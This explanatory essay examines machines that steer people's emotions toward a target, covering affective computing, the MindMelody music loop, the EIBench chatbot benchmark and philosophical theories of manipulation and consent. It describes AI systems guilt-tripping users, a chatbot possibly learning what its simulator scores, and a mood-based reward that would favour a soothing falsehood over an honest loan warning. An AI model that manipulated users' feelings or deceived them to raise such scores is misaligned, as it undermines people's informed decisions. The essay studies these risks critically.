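# Consent and manipulation when machines steer people's emotions toward a goal

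## Emotions, influence and consent: the basic concepts

Emotional steering is influence by a system that estimates a person's emotional state, holds a target for that state, and acts to reduce the difference between the estimate and the target. For example, a music app might pick slower songs when a listener's pulse rises, or a chatbot might adjust its wording until an upset user calms down. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about when such steering is manipulation, whether a good result or the person's permission can make it acceptable, and what the law should forbid. They often use the same words, especially "manipulation", to mean different things, so the basic concepts need careful definition.

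The engineering behind machines that steer emotions comes from affective computing, the field that builds machines to detect, simulate or influence emotion. The field got its name at MIT in the 1990s, and the engineer Rosalind Picard defined it in a 1997 book as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". Tuschling and Weber-Guskar point out in *Normative Issues of Affective Computing* that Picard's book already had a chapter on the field's dangers, including manipulation.

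### Mara and the loan

Mara has until tomorrow to decide whether to sign a loan, and she is anxious about it. An app on her phone detects her anxiety from her typing and her watch's pulse sensor, and its goal is to calm her. It can do this in three ways. It can explain what she would pay each month and what happens if she misses a payment. It can play slow music. Or it can make her feel guilty for doubting, by telling her that people went to a lot of trouble to get her this offer. Suppose all three would leave her equally calm an hour later.

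We don't know whether the loan is a trap, with an interest rate that triples after the first year, or an ordinary loan that Mara can easily afford. We also don't know whether Mara or the lender chose calm as the target.

Most people will probably think the guilt message is worse than the explanation. Saying why is harder, because Mara ends up equally calm, and knowing what to think about the music is harder still.

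### What a feeling is about

Psychologists often describe a feeling by its valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and its arousal, meaning how activated the person is, from sleep to frenzy. *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) arranges words for feelings around a circle with these scales as its axes, placing pleasure at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90, distress at 135 and displeasure at 180. Mara's anxiety is near distress, unpleasant and activated. Calm is roughly opposite, pleasant and low in arousal. A machine can therefore store her present state and its target state for her as two points.

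Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, called what such a point describes "core affect" and compared it to felt body temperature. A person can notice being hot without knowing why. People likewise have no direct access to the causes of their core affect and have to guess at them. Russell cites work by Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2000), who changed people's core affect with subliminal stimuli and found that the same change could appear as a mood in some circumstances and as liking for a drink in others. So if slow music calms Mara, she could mistake the calm for a sign that the loan is all right. The drink result makes this plausible, but it does not show how often people would make that mistake about a contract.

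The two numbers, valence and arousal, don't capture what a feeling is about. *Emotions, moods, and intentionality* distinguishes an emotion from a mood by asking what the feeling is of or about. Someone afraid of a loose tiger can answer at once, while someone in a gloomy mood may have no answer or only a vague one, such as "everything". Mara is anxious about the loan, and after a week of bad sleep she may also be in an anxious mood, which would make her quicker to see threats wherever she looks, according to *The Anxious Mind* (Kurth, 2018). The emotion and the mood can have the same valence and arousal.

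Because an emotion is about something, it can be right or wrong about that thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) distinguishes the particular object of an emotion, here the loan, from its formal object, the property that a person implicitly ascribes to the loan by having that emotion about it. The property is danger for fear, a slight for anger and a loss for sadness. An emotion is fitting when its particular object has the property. A swimmer's fear of a nearby shark is fitting. Fear of a lifelike remote-controlled replica is unfitting because the replica is harmless. That fear is still warranted, though, because warrant depends on the person's evidence, and everything the swimmer could see pointed to danger.

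Whether an emotion fits is also separate from whether it is useful or morally decent. Amusement at a sexist joke can fit, if the joke is funny, and still be wrong. A customer who has lost the receipt may get a refund by shouting at a blameless clerk, so the anger is useful even though it doesn't fit. Likewise, Mara would probably sleep better tonight if she were calm, even if the loan is a trap. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book *Rational Sentimentalism*, to be fearsome is to merit fear. Calming Mara with music doesn't change the loan, so its tripling interest rate merits as much fear as before.

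Anxiety complicates this a little because it differs from plain fear. Kurth treats it as a response to problematic uncertainty: a person who doesn't know how real a possible threat is feels an unease that prompts caution and a search for information. In one of Kurth's examples, the neurosurgeon Henry Marsh decides when to stop cutting into a tumour partly by noticing a rise in his anxiety, which he attributes to experience. If the loan later turns out to be harmless, fear of it would be unfitting, but if Kurth is right, Mara's anxiety tonight can still be fitting because she doesn't yet know whether the loan is harmless.

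This offers a first way to distinguish the three methods. A good explanation relieves Mara's anxiety by removing the uncertainty it was based on. If the loan terms are bad, the explanation should leave her with a fitting fear, and an app that aims for calm would then count it as a failure. Slow music lowers the anxiety but leaves the uncertainty in place. Russell calls this "affect regulation", meaning action aimed directly at core affect without addressing what the feeling is about. The guilt message introduces a new emotion, which is fitting only when someone has done wrong, and Mara wrongs nobody by hesitating over a loan.

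It is less clear whether the calm from the music could itself be unfitting. If a mood is not about anything, it cannot be unfitting. But some philosophers, including Peter Goldie, hold that a mood is about the world as a whole. On that view, a serene mood before signing a ruinous contract might be unfitting.

### What counts as emotional steering

People often steer their own feelings. *Digital Emotion Regulation on Social Media* (Verma, Islam and colleagues, 2023) reports that about a third of music streaming on smartphones is meant to change how the listener feels. It describes emotion regulation as a four-stage cycle: a person recognises the need for a change, picks a strategy, carries it out, and checks whether more is needed. A system that steers someone's emotions runs much the same cycle from outside the person.

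The definition has three parts (an estimate, a target and a corrective action), and an influence that lacks any of them falls outside it. A relaxation recording has a purpose but makes no estimate, so it plays the same waves whether the listener is frantic or asleep. A camera that only logs drivers' anger makes an estimate but has no target. A friend's gloomy message may lower Mara's mood through what psychologists call emotional contagion, the spontaneous spread of feeling by exposure, but it involves no estimate, target or correction.

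Recommender systems are a harder case. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) uses YouTube's as an example of influence that is non-accidental even though it need not reflect anyone's intention, because the system's goal of maximising engagement explains why it influences people as it does. Suppose such a system makes viewers angry, non-accidentally, because angry viewers stay longer. Its target is still viewing time, so it does not count as emotional steering in the sense used here, though it may be wrong in other ways. It would count if its engineers added an anger score and had the system hold viewers near a chosen level. The two designs are similar, and viewers may be unable to tell them apart.

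Some influence on people's emotions is unavoidable, but that does not by itself justify aiming it at a goal. Any app affects mood to some degree, if only through its colours, and someone has to choose the colours. Defenders of nudges (small design choices meant to lead people to better decisions) argue from similar cases. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, or at least put one of them first, so they argue that the surgeon may as well pick the one that leads to the better choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Jones is bound to bump into other passengers, but it does not follow that Jones may deliberately bump a rival for the same job out of the closing doors. This response leaves open whether emotional steering can be justified in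 other ways.

### Rational persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Rational persuasion influences a person by offering reasons they can weigh. Coercion uses threats or pressure so strong that the person has no reasonable alternative. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes coercion in terms of "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of violence. As a working definition, manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think needs a justification.

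A great deal of harmless influence is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the interviewer almost no evidence of how they look on an ordinary day, but hardly anyone would call that manipulative. Philosophers dispute what else makes influence manipulative. Some point to concealment, and others to indifference to reasons, faulty mental states or pressure. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google, define manipulation by AI models more narrowly, as output that exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making.

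The explanation Mara gets is rational persuasion so long as it is accurate and fair. It could be accurate but unfair if it emphasized the low first-year payments and didn't mention the jump in the rate until the final screen. The guilt message is the clearest case of manipulation, since guilt trips appear on nearly everyone's list of examples. It isn't coercion, because nothing happens to Mara if she puts the phone down. The music contains no reasons or threats, and whether it is manipulative like the guilt trip, or not, like the interview suit, depends on which definition of manipulation is right.

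Emotion is compatible with good reasoning. Telling Mara that her rate will triple may frighten her, but it also gives her an excellent reason to walk away. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good deliberation includes relevant emotional information, and they concede that their distinction is hard to sustain in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence about the benefits of exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. Messages from real apps will often be similarly mixed.

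### Two questions about manipulation

A theory of manipulation must answer two questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation calls the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) and the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). People can agree on one and disagree on the other. For example, two people may both call the guilt message manipulative, while one of them thinks it excusable because the loan will save Mara from eviction.

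The answers constrain each other, though, because anyone who defines manipulation broadly has to judge it more leniently. If manipulation were every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and were always wrong whatever the consequences, then it would never be permissible to comfort a friend with a hug, which few people would accept.

On a common, more lenient view, manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it counts against an act but other considerations may outweigh it. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On the pro tanto view, the interrogator does right on balance because lives are saved, but the manipulation still counts against the act, so honest means would have been better if they had worked with no added drawbacks. On a rival view, manipulation is only presumptively wrong (philosophers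 say "prima facie"). The presumption can fail altogether, and then there is nothing to regret and no reason to look for a more honest method.

The philosopher Marcia Baron has defended a combination of the two views, which seems the most sensible starting point for emotional steering. The presumption of wrongdoing sometimes fails, since a playwright who works on the audience's feelings does nothing wrong. Where the presumption holds, the wrong is pro tanto, meaning that it counts against the act but can be outweighed. If the guilt message pushes Mara into a loan that saves her from eviction, that outcome may justify the message on balance, but she can still object that the app could have explained the terms instead.

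### Autonomy, consent and therapy

Many objections to manipulation appeal to autonomy, or self-rule. A person is autonomous to the extent that they act on plans they have chosen for themselves. Consent is one of the main ways people exercise autonomy. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, competent adults can, by consenting, permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. Valid consent is permission given by a competent person who understands what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* adds that people consent to an act under a certain description, which matters for software. If Mara taps a button labelled "help me relax", she has plausibly agreed to slow music but probably not to a guilt trip, even though that would also leave her calm.

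She consented twice, once when she let the app steer her feelings and once when she signed the loan. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. If the same is true of contracts, a signature that the guilt message produced is in doubt, even if she freely installed the app.

Finally, therapy is treatment that aims to relieve a person's disorder or distress for that person's own benefit, given with their agreement by someone who answers to professional standards. It often changes feelings on purpose, so the technique used does not determine whether something is therapy. Slow breathing is therapy when a therapist teaches it to Mara to ease her lifelong dread of money, but not when a lender's app talks her through it the night before she signs in order to get her signature, even if it slows her pulse just as much.

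## How a machine steers a feeling toward a target

To steer Mara toward calm, an app has to keep measuring how each of its actions affects her and use the result to choose the next one. Engineers call this a closed loop. A thermostat controls temperature this way, and two research systems from 2026 apply the same method to feelings, one through music and the other through conversation.

### MindMelody: music that follows the brain

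MindMelody generates music for a listener who wears electroencephalography (EEG) electrodes, which record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The system acts on the listener only through sound, unlike implants that stimulate the brain directly.

Each round has four steps. A neural network takes a stretch of EEG, cut into four-second windows, and estimates the listener's valence and arousal and how they are changing. A large language model, which can look up reference material, then writes a plan: an emotional trajectory for the listener, and the tempo, texture and changes in loudness that should bring it about. A music generator turns the plan into audio. Finally, the system records new EEG after the listener has heard the music, estimates the state again, and works out where to aim next:

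next target = current estimate + step size × (final target − current estimate)

Suppose a listener has an estimated valence of 4 and arousal of 6, on scales from 1 to 9. The final target is (6, 4), which is fairly pleasant and fairly calm. The gap is +2 for valence and −2 for arousal. With a step size of 0.5, the system aims to close half the gap, so the next target is (5, 5). If the music works as planned, the next estimate is (5, 5) and the target after that is (5.5, 4.5), so the gap halves each round. With a step size of 1, the first target would be (6, 4). If the music has no effect, the estimate stays at (4, 6) and the next target is (5, 5) again, so the system doesn't push harder after a failed attempt.

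The rule uses only valence and arousal, so the system would respond the same way to Mara's worry about the loan and to a general anxious mood if the two had the same scores.

MindMelody tested the estimator on DEAP, a public collection of EEG recordings from 32 people who watched 40 one-minute music videos and rated their own valence and arousal. For people whose recordings weren't used to train it, the estimator was right about 77% of the time for valence and 72% for arousal. Accuracy on DEAP usually means telling high from low, where guessing would be right about half the time, but the update rule needs the actual numbers. The estimated numbers scored 0.43 for valence and 0.39 for arousal on a measure of agreement with people's own ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The estimator can often tell a pleasant state from an unpleasant one, but it is much less reliable about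 whether a pleasant state is a 6 or an 8.

The developers also ran a pilot study. Each participant tried four conditions in random order, without knowing which was which: the full system, two simpler versions of it, and a playlist chosen by a person. Valence rose by an average of 0.22 with the full system and 0.18 with the playlist. Participants rated the full system slightly more helpful than the playlist (4.18 against 4.01 out of 5) but found the playlist more natural. The developers' description of the pilot doesn't give the number of participants, so readers can't tell whether the 0.04 difference in valence, which is smaller than the spread of results within either condition, is more than chance.

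The valence figures have a further problem, because the study used EEG both to steer the music and to estimate valence before and after listening. This may favour MindMelody over a playlist that ignored the EEG. The helpfulness ratings don't have this flaw, and they show a similar pattern. MindMelody seems to have done about as well as a hand-picked playlist, which is respectable for music that a machine composes on the spot. The developers describe the pilot as non-clinical and don't treat it as proof that the system works as therapy.

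### When the estimate is wrong

The loop stops correcting when the estimate reaches the target, even if the listener's actual state is different. Suppose the estimator always puts arousal two points too high and the target is 4. The system records a success only when the listener has dropped to 2. Someone who was at 4 from the start registers as 6 and gets unnecessary calming music. A constant error like this does more harm than one that varies from round to round, because the system checks its results with the same estimator. The next reading may correct a varying error, and a small step size limits how big a change the system attempts based on one reading.

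Mara's app could easily make such an error. If she has just run upstairs, the app may register her high pulse as anxiety about a loan she isn't thinking about.

With simpler equipment, the estimate of a person's emotion may carry almost no information. Monroy-D'Croz, Ramirez-Melendez and Cespedes-Guevara (2026), in *A Minimalist Brain–Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification*, used only two electrode positions on the forehead. They adapted the music generator from an early closed-loop prototype with 14 EEG channels, which Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues (2019) described in *A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation*. Twenty-two volunteers each did 16 trials of 30 seconds, trying to feel happy in half and sad in the other half, for instance by recalling a success or a loss. During each trial, the system turned its running estimate of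 their emotion into music, with faster tempos for higher arousal and brighter harmonies for higher valence.

The estimate did not reliably differ between happy and sad trials. The instructed emotion, together with its course over time, accounted for 0.40% of the variation in the signal, and about 76% was unexplained. Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues state that their data do not support a claim of successful emotion decoding.

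The volunteers may well have made themselves happy and sad despite this result, but the study didn't measure their feelings directly. The result doesn't refute MindMelody either, because MindMelody uses a trained network, while this study used a fixed formula comparing the left and right sides of the forehead.

The loop kept producing music throughout, and some volunteers reported that the music matched the emotion they were aiming for, but their reports were not systematically related to the signal. People inside such a loop may be poor judges of whether it is tracking them. *BEAMERS* (Li, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2022), a paper on another EEG music system, cites earlier research in which users accepted a machine's account of their feelings even when it contradicted their own.

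Closed loops are also hard to test, because the music changes the brain activity the system measures. A shift in the signal could come from the volunteer's effort or from a reaction to the music. Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues recommend playing some participants music generated from another person's EEG, which would separate the two. None of the four conditions in MindMelody's pilot used this control.

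High scores on standard datasets can overstate how well an estimator detects emotion. In *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, Xu and Plataniotis (2026) examined datasets in which researchers had fixed each video's emotion label in advance. An estimator can get these labels right by recognising which video a person is watching, without detecting the person's emotion. When Xu and Plataniotis tested published estimators on new people and new videos together, accuracy fell by between 2 and 44 percentage points. DEAP is less vulnerable to this problem because its labels are the viewers' own ratings, but viewers tend to agree about which videos are pleasant, so recognising the video could help there too.

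The problem isn't limited to EEG. In an experiment reported in *MathBuddy* (2025), a mathematics tutor's labels for students' emotions matched the students' own corrections 60% of the time. The tutor identified 98% of the negative moments but often missed neutral and positive ones. A calming app with the same bias would keep trying to soothe people who were fine. Many systems also give a single label, such as "sad", without indicating any uncertainty, which *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026) criticises as false precision. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes labels that inform a person's decision from labels that trigger an automated response. Uncertainty matters most when the response is automated, as it always is in a closed loop.

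Even a perfect estimate would leave the effect of the music uncertain, because a listener can recognise a song as sad and feel comforted by it. *AffectMachine-Pop* (Agres, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that composes pop music for any chosen valence and arousal. The researchers had 24 people rate the emotion they perceived in 39 excerpts, and left what the listeners felt to future work. MindMelody's automatic tests have the same limit, since they score the emotion the audio expresses.

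### The same loop with other targets

The update rule works for any final target, including an unpleasant one. *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* describes a system that selects songs using EEG from inside the ear. Its developers built some playlists to increase pleasure and others to reduce it, and the first kind produced more chills and higher pleasure ratings. The comparison was meant to test the method, but it also shows that the same equipment can serve opposite goals.

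The target can also come from the listener. In Li and colleagues' system, each of the five participants used two sliders to set the change in valence and arousal they wanted, and the program looked for a song that it predicted would move them in that direction. In MindMelody, by contrast, a language model writes the trajectory.

In cars, the target comes from road safety. Braun, Weber and Alt (2021) report in *Affective Automotive User Interfaces* that researchers generally consider drivers safest at medium arousal and with fairly positive feelings. Very pleasant feelings tend to bring high arousal, which makes driving worse. In *Multimodal Drivers' Emotion Recognition and Safety-Oriented Intervention for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Liu, Mengke and colleagues (2026) designed an assistant that estimates emotion from the driver's voice, analyses an image of the road, and gives a safety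 warning before any emotional support. They trained it on recordings of emotional speech paired with unrelated road scenes, so their results show that the design is feasible but not that it calms real drivers.

### EIBench: scoring a conversation by how the user ends up

Developers can train chatbots to steer people's emotions with words. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,222 role-play scenarios for testing and training "emotion management". A chatbot talks to a second language model, the simulator, which plays the user. The training does not use real users' approval.

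The simulator scores the user's negative emotion and "relational state" from 0 to 100. The relational state is roughly the user's willingness to engage with the chatbot and trust it. After each chatbot reply, the simulator writes a short reflection, updates both scores, and answers in character. Its instructions limit most changes to 8 points per turn. A training conversation lasts at most eight turns.

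Every scenario has three anchors, which are pairs of values for these two numbers. The start anchor is where the user begins, the success anchor is a realistic good ending, and the failure anchor is a clear breakdown. Here is an invented example:

| | Start | Success | Failure | End of conversation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Negative emotion | 80 | 30 | 100 | 55 |
| Willingness to engage | 20 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

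If a number has moved toward its success anchor, its score is the fraction of the distance covered:

(end − start) / (success − start)

If it has moved toward failure, its score is the fraction of that distance, with a minus sign:

−(end − start) / (failure − start)

Each of the two scores is limited to between −1 and +1, and the final score is their average. In the example, negative emotion has fallen by 25 of the 50 points required for success, which gives 0.5. Willingness to engage has risen by 10 of 40, which gives 0.25. The final score is 0.375, or +37.5 on the scale Zhu and colleagues use for comparing models.

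The target state in this system is the success anchor. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro proposes it and the other two anchors, just as a model writes the trajectory in MindMelody. Gemini uses a rubric that ties each range of numbers to visible behaviour, and a second model audits the anchors and may change any that are clearly unreasonable. People wrote or collected the situations for the 213 test scenarios, including the desired outcome, and checked the resulting anchors by hand. For the 2,009 training scenarios, Gemini expanded short prompts into full situations and also proposed the anchors.

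### Training on changes in mood

A score at the end of a conversation doesn't reveal which reply helped. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a reward for each turn:

turn reward = ½ × (fall in negative emotion / 100) + ½ × (rise in willingness to engage / 100)

A reply that lowers negative emotion by 6 points and raises willingness to engage by 4 earns a turn reward of 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. The training method runs each scenario eight times and strengthens the behaviour in the conversations that ended with above-average scores. Within a conversation, it adds credit to replies whose turn reward was above that conversation's average and takes credit from the others. These adjustments cancel out, so the conversation's total credit stays the same.

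The method raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, from −22.4 to +22.4. The negative score means that the original model usually left the simulated user worse off. Without the turn rewards, the same training raised the score only to −4.9. In one test scenario, a customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, although the limit is 14 days. The original model repeated the policy almost word for word and scored −0.81. The trained model asked what had gone wrong, then offered to log a request for the missing feature and apply a credit, and scored +0.38.

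Part of the gain may come from the chatbot learning what one simulator scores highly. With a different company's model playing the user, the trained chatbot scored +16.6, lower but still far above the −23.7 it started from. Zhu and colleagues also had people play the user in 4,416 side-by-side comparisons of the 15 chatbots on their leaderboard. The resulting ranking agreed fairly well with the main simulator's (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be identical order), which is decent evidence that the simulator's scores separate better chatbots from worse ones. But the comparisons did not include the specially trained versions, and the people were acting out a profile, so we can conclude little from them about how the training would change the feelings of someone like Mara.

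Another example is *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which represents a simulated user's unmet needs for empathy as a point in three dimensions. At the origin, (0, 0, 0), the chatbot has met all of them. *MICA* rewards each reply by how much closer it brings the user to the origin. In an invented example, a reply that moves the user from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0) reduces the distance from 5 to 3, so the reward is 2.

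### Steering someone who has not complained

EIBench has four kinds of scene. In "Support" scenes, the user is upset about an outside event, such as losing a job. In "Defense" scenes, the user puts pressure on the chatbot, as the customer does over the refund. In "Repair" scenes, the chatbot has made a mistake and must win back trust. In all three, the user has a grievance or sorrow that the chatbot can respond to.

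In "charm" scenes, by contrast, the chatbot speaks first, to someone who has voiced no distress, and tries to build rapport. In one example, it plays an outgoing first-year student who has just met a reserved roommate. It succeeds if the roommate becomes less guarded and more willing to talk. The chatbot should use light humour and respect the roommate's boundaries. This is friendly, everyday behaviour, but the target is a change that the roommate never asked for. Reserve toward a stranger may also be sensible, yet the scoring treats it as something to reduce. About a quarter of the scenarios are of this kind, and training raised Qwen3-8B's score on them from +14.6 to +37.8.

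### What the score leaves out

The final EIBench score depends on the simulated user's final state, not on how the chatbot produced it. In the refund scenario, the score would be the same if the promised credit never arrived, because the conversation is over by then. The formula also has no term for whether the chatbot kept to the refund policy, even though keeping a boundary is the point of Defense scenes. The turn rewards don't account for this either, because they measure only changes in the user's state.

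The chatbot's methods can matter indirectly. The simulator is instructed to penalize lecturing, stock phrases and repeated tactics, and a simulated user who notices a trick may lose trust. But the chatbot isn't penalized for a trick that the user doesn't notice.

Other designs measure more than the user's final emotion. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained a chatbot for practical tasks with a reward of +1, 0 or −1 for the simulated user's next emotion and a separate reward for completing the task. A pleasant conversation that fails at the task therefore misses part of the reward. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) limits chatbots to emotion-regulation strategies that psychologists have validated. It also tracks the user's emotional state through a series of disturbances, whereas EIBench scores it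 only at the end.

The difference would matter to Mara if her loan were a trap and her app's developers scored the app with the invented anchors in the table. An honest explanation of the tripling rate would raise her negative emotion from 80 to 90, which scores −0.5. Her gratitude for the warning would raise her willingness to engage from 20 to 40, which scores +0.5, for a total of 0. A soothing falsehood that left her negative emotion at 55 and her willingness to engage at 30 would score 0.375, so training on this score would favour the falsehood.

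## The view that steering is manipulation when it is hidden or indifferent to reasons

A score like EIBench's measures how a user ends up feeling, but not how the chatbot brought that about. Many philosophers think that whether an influence is manipulation depends on how it works. The simplest version of this view is that manipulation bypasses reason, meaning it changes what people do or feel without engaging their capacity to weigh considerations and decide.

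### Bypassing reason

Subliminal advertising is the standard example. If a message to drink Coke, flashed too briefly to notice, could send people to the fridge, almost everyone would call it manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such techniques almost certainly work far less well than people imagine. The philosopher Eric Cave describes a related kind, "motive manipulation", which works on motives the person isn't conscious of. In one of his examples, a reluctant theatregoer triggers a companion's buried compulsion to check the stove, so they turn back and miss the play. Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation works this way.

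Most of this steering works through a person's reasoning. To feel guilty about doubting the loan, Mara has to understand the app's message, believe that people went to some trouble for her, and conclude that she owes them something. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives the example of a candidate with no religious belief who quotes Scripture to religious voters. The trick depends on the voters' ability to infer that the candidate is like them and so deserves their vote.

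The looser view that manipulation is any non-rational influence on a decision covers too much. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body can influence people who already know the facts, but they aren't obviously manipulative. Neither is asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do.

Perhaps such appeals are rational after all, because a vivid picture helps a smoker take a real danger seriously. But then a defender of the theory has to say which emotional appeals count as reasons. The news that Mara's rate will triple and the guilt message both work on her feelings, and the theory was supposed to explain the difference between them. Noggle and Barnhill, whose theories the next section covers, ask whether the feeling suits the situation. Another approach is to ask whether the person can see the influence.

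### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, or more fully as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Persuasion and coercion are open by comparison. A mugging victim knows why they are handing over their wallet, whereas people who discover they were manipulated feel "played" because they realise they didn't understand their own motives at the time.

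This view fits emotional steering well. If Russell is right that people have to guess at the causes of their core affect, they can easily miss an influence that works by shifting it. Susser and colleagues add that someone used to a phone pays attention to the messages and maps on it and hardly notices the device. Software can also time its influence to a person's emotional state. They cite an Australian newspaper's 2017 report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. Susser and colleagues also imagine a bank that advertises high-interest loans to people it knows are desperate for money, which is uncomfortably close to Mara's situation.

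It isn't obvious what has to be hidden, though. Mara knows she installed a calming app, but she may not know that her pulse determined tonight's song, or who decided that she should be calm. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether the hidden thing must be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the message was produced. If it is the last, an unlabelled AI-written explanation of the loan would be manipulative even if it were accurate and fair. Susser and colleagues don't address this directly, but they say that telling people they are targets isn't enough to neutralise manipulation. People must also understand who is influencing them, how and why. By that standard, a notice reading "this app responds to your mood" would leave a good deal hidden.

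Susser and colleagues think hidden influence is harmful because it violates autonomy. An autonomous person can think through their choices and act on them, and would endorse their own goals and reasons on reflection. Hidden influence can move people toward ends they haven't chosen, or make them act for reasons that aren't their own. Suppose the music gets Mara to sign by making her feel calm. She may wrongly believe she signed because the terms looked fine.

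She would be just as wrong if the loan were a good one. Susser and colleagues hold that even well-meant manipulation does harm, because it damages the process of deciding. They imagine a person who loses a lifelong bad habit overnight and is happy to be rid of it but confused and suspicious about the cause. They allow that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh the harm.

### Manipulation in plain sight

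Some manipulation is not hidden. A teenager who nags for a new phone makes both the pressure and its purpose obvious. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows a case from Barnhill about a father who thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk adds a digital case in which Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money. She tries to ignore them but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

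Susser and colleagues anticipated cases like these. They suspect that an open guilt-tripper has usually tried to be covert and failed. They also argue that once people know about an influence, it becomes one more factor for them to consider. On their view, if Mara sees how the guilt message works, the app has only attempted to manipulate her. Zaire is fictional, so her case is not evidence that knowledge fails to protect people, but many readers will recognise the experience.

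Klenk objects on more theoretical grounds that the hidden-influence definition makes manipulation depend on how the victim responds. Suppose a car salesperson says "imagine what your colleagues would think" to play on a buyer's pride. By that definition, if the buyer sees through it, perhaps by luck, the salesperson hasn't manipulated anyone, even though the same remark would have been manipulation with a less alert customer. Klenk worries that this shifts blame onto victims who could have noticed, and encourages governments to educate users when they should be regulating companies.

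This objection seems weaker than the examples. Susser and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful manipulation, and people can condemn a failed attempt just as they condemn a failed burglary. The father is the harder case for Susser and colleagues because he isn't trying to hide anything.

Klenk also says that the definition is too broad, since much legitimate influence works through mental shortcuts that people don't notice. This objection is weaker against Susser and colleagues' definition, which also requires intent and the exploitation of a weakness. Their definition seems to capture an important kind of manipulation, but it leaves out others, including the guilt trip, which most people would name first.

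### Does manipulation always reduce autonomy?

In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock (2019) deny that manipulation undermines autonomy by definition. They think manipulation is related to loss of autonomy as bottles are to plastic. Many bottles are plastic, but someone has to look at a particular bottle to find out whether it is.

Klenk and Hancock imagine an app called Breakthrough, whose creator wants people to live according to their own judgment. It reminds users of their goals, shows them how social expectations may have shaped those goals, and prompts them to reconsider. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends, whose company had come to seem merely conventional, and trains for a triathlon. She endorses these changes on reflection, so she meets the usual tests of autonomy. Yet Klenk and Hancock have a "nagging sense" that the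 app has too much power over her, and they conclude that it manipulates her without making her less autonomous.

The example isn't very convincing. Showing someone what shaped her choices and inviting her to think again looks a lot like offering reasons, and a reader who doesn't share the sense that the app manipulates Cordula can deny that it does. She might not be manipulated even on Klenk's own definition, which comes next.

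Klenk and Hancock also make a better, more general argument. Whenever a person endorses a motive, we can ask how they came to endorse it, and then how they came to hold the views behind that endorsement. Manipulation could have occurred at any stage. If autonomy required a history entirely free of manipulation, almost nobody would have it, so any achievable kind of autonomy has to tolerate some manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more everyday example, in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to hold her to her decision, which arguably leaves her more autonomous overall.

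Susser and colleagues could still say that the friend damaged the way she decided, if only briefly. But Klenk and Hancock seem right that calling an influence "manipulation" doesn't settle whether it reduces autonomy. To know whether a calming app makes Mara less autonomous, someone would have to study what it does to her decisions.

### The indifference view

Klenk's alternative looks at why the influencer chose a particular method. On the indifference view, manipulation is influence that aims at some goal by means that the influencer did not choose in order to reveal reasons to the person. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk sets this out as two conditions. An influencer acts manipulatively toward someone when both of them hold, and only then:

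- (a) the influencer has a goal for how the person will act, think or feel, and uses some method to bring it about, and
- (b) the influencer doesn't care whether that method helps the person see any reasons they may have to respond in that way.

Emotional steering always meets condition (a), because it always has a target state, so everything depends on (b).

A manipulator can meet condition (b) and still care a great deal about whether the person has good reasons. Parents often know that a child has excellent reasons to do something, and still use whatever method gets it done. The lender might likewise believe that the loan is good for Mara, but the app still meets condition (b) if it sends the guilt message simply because guilt works.

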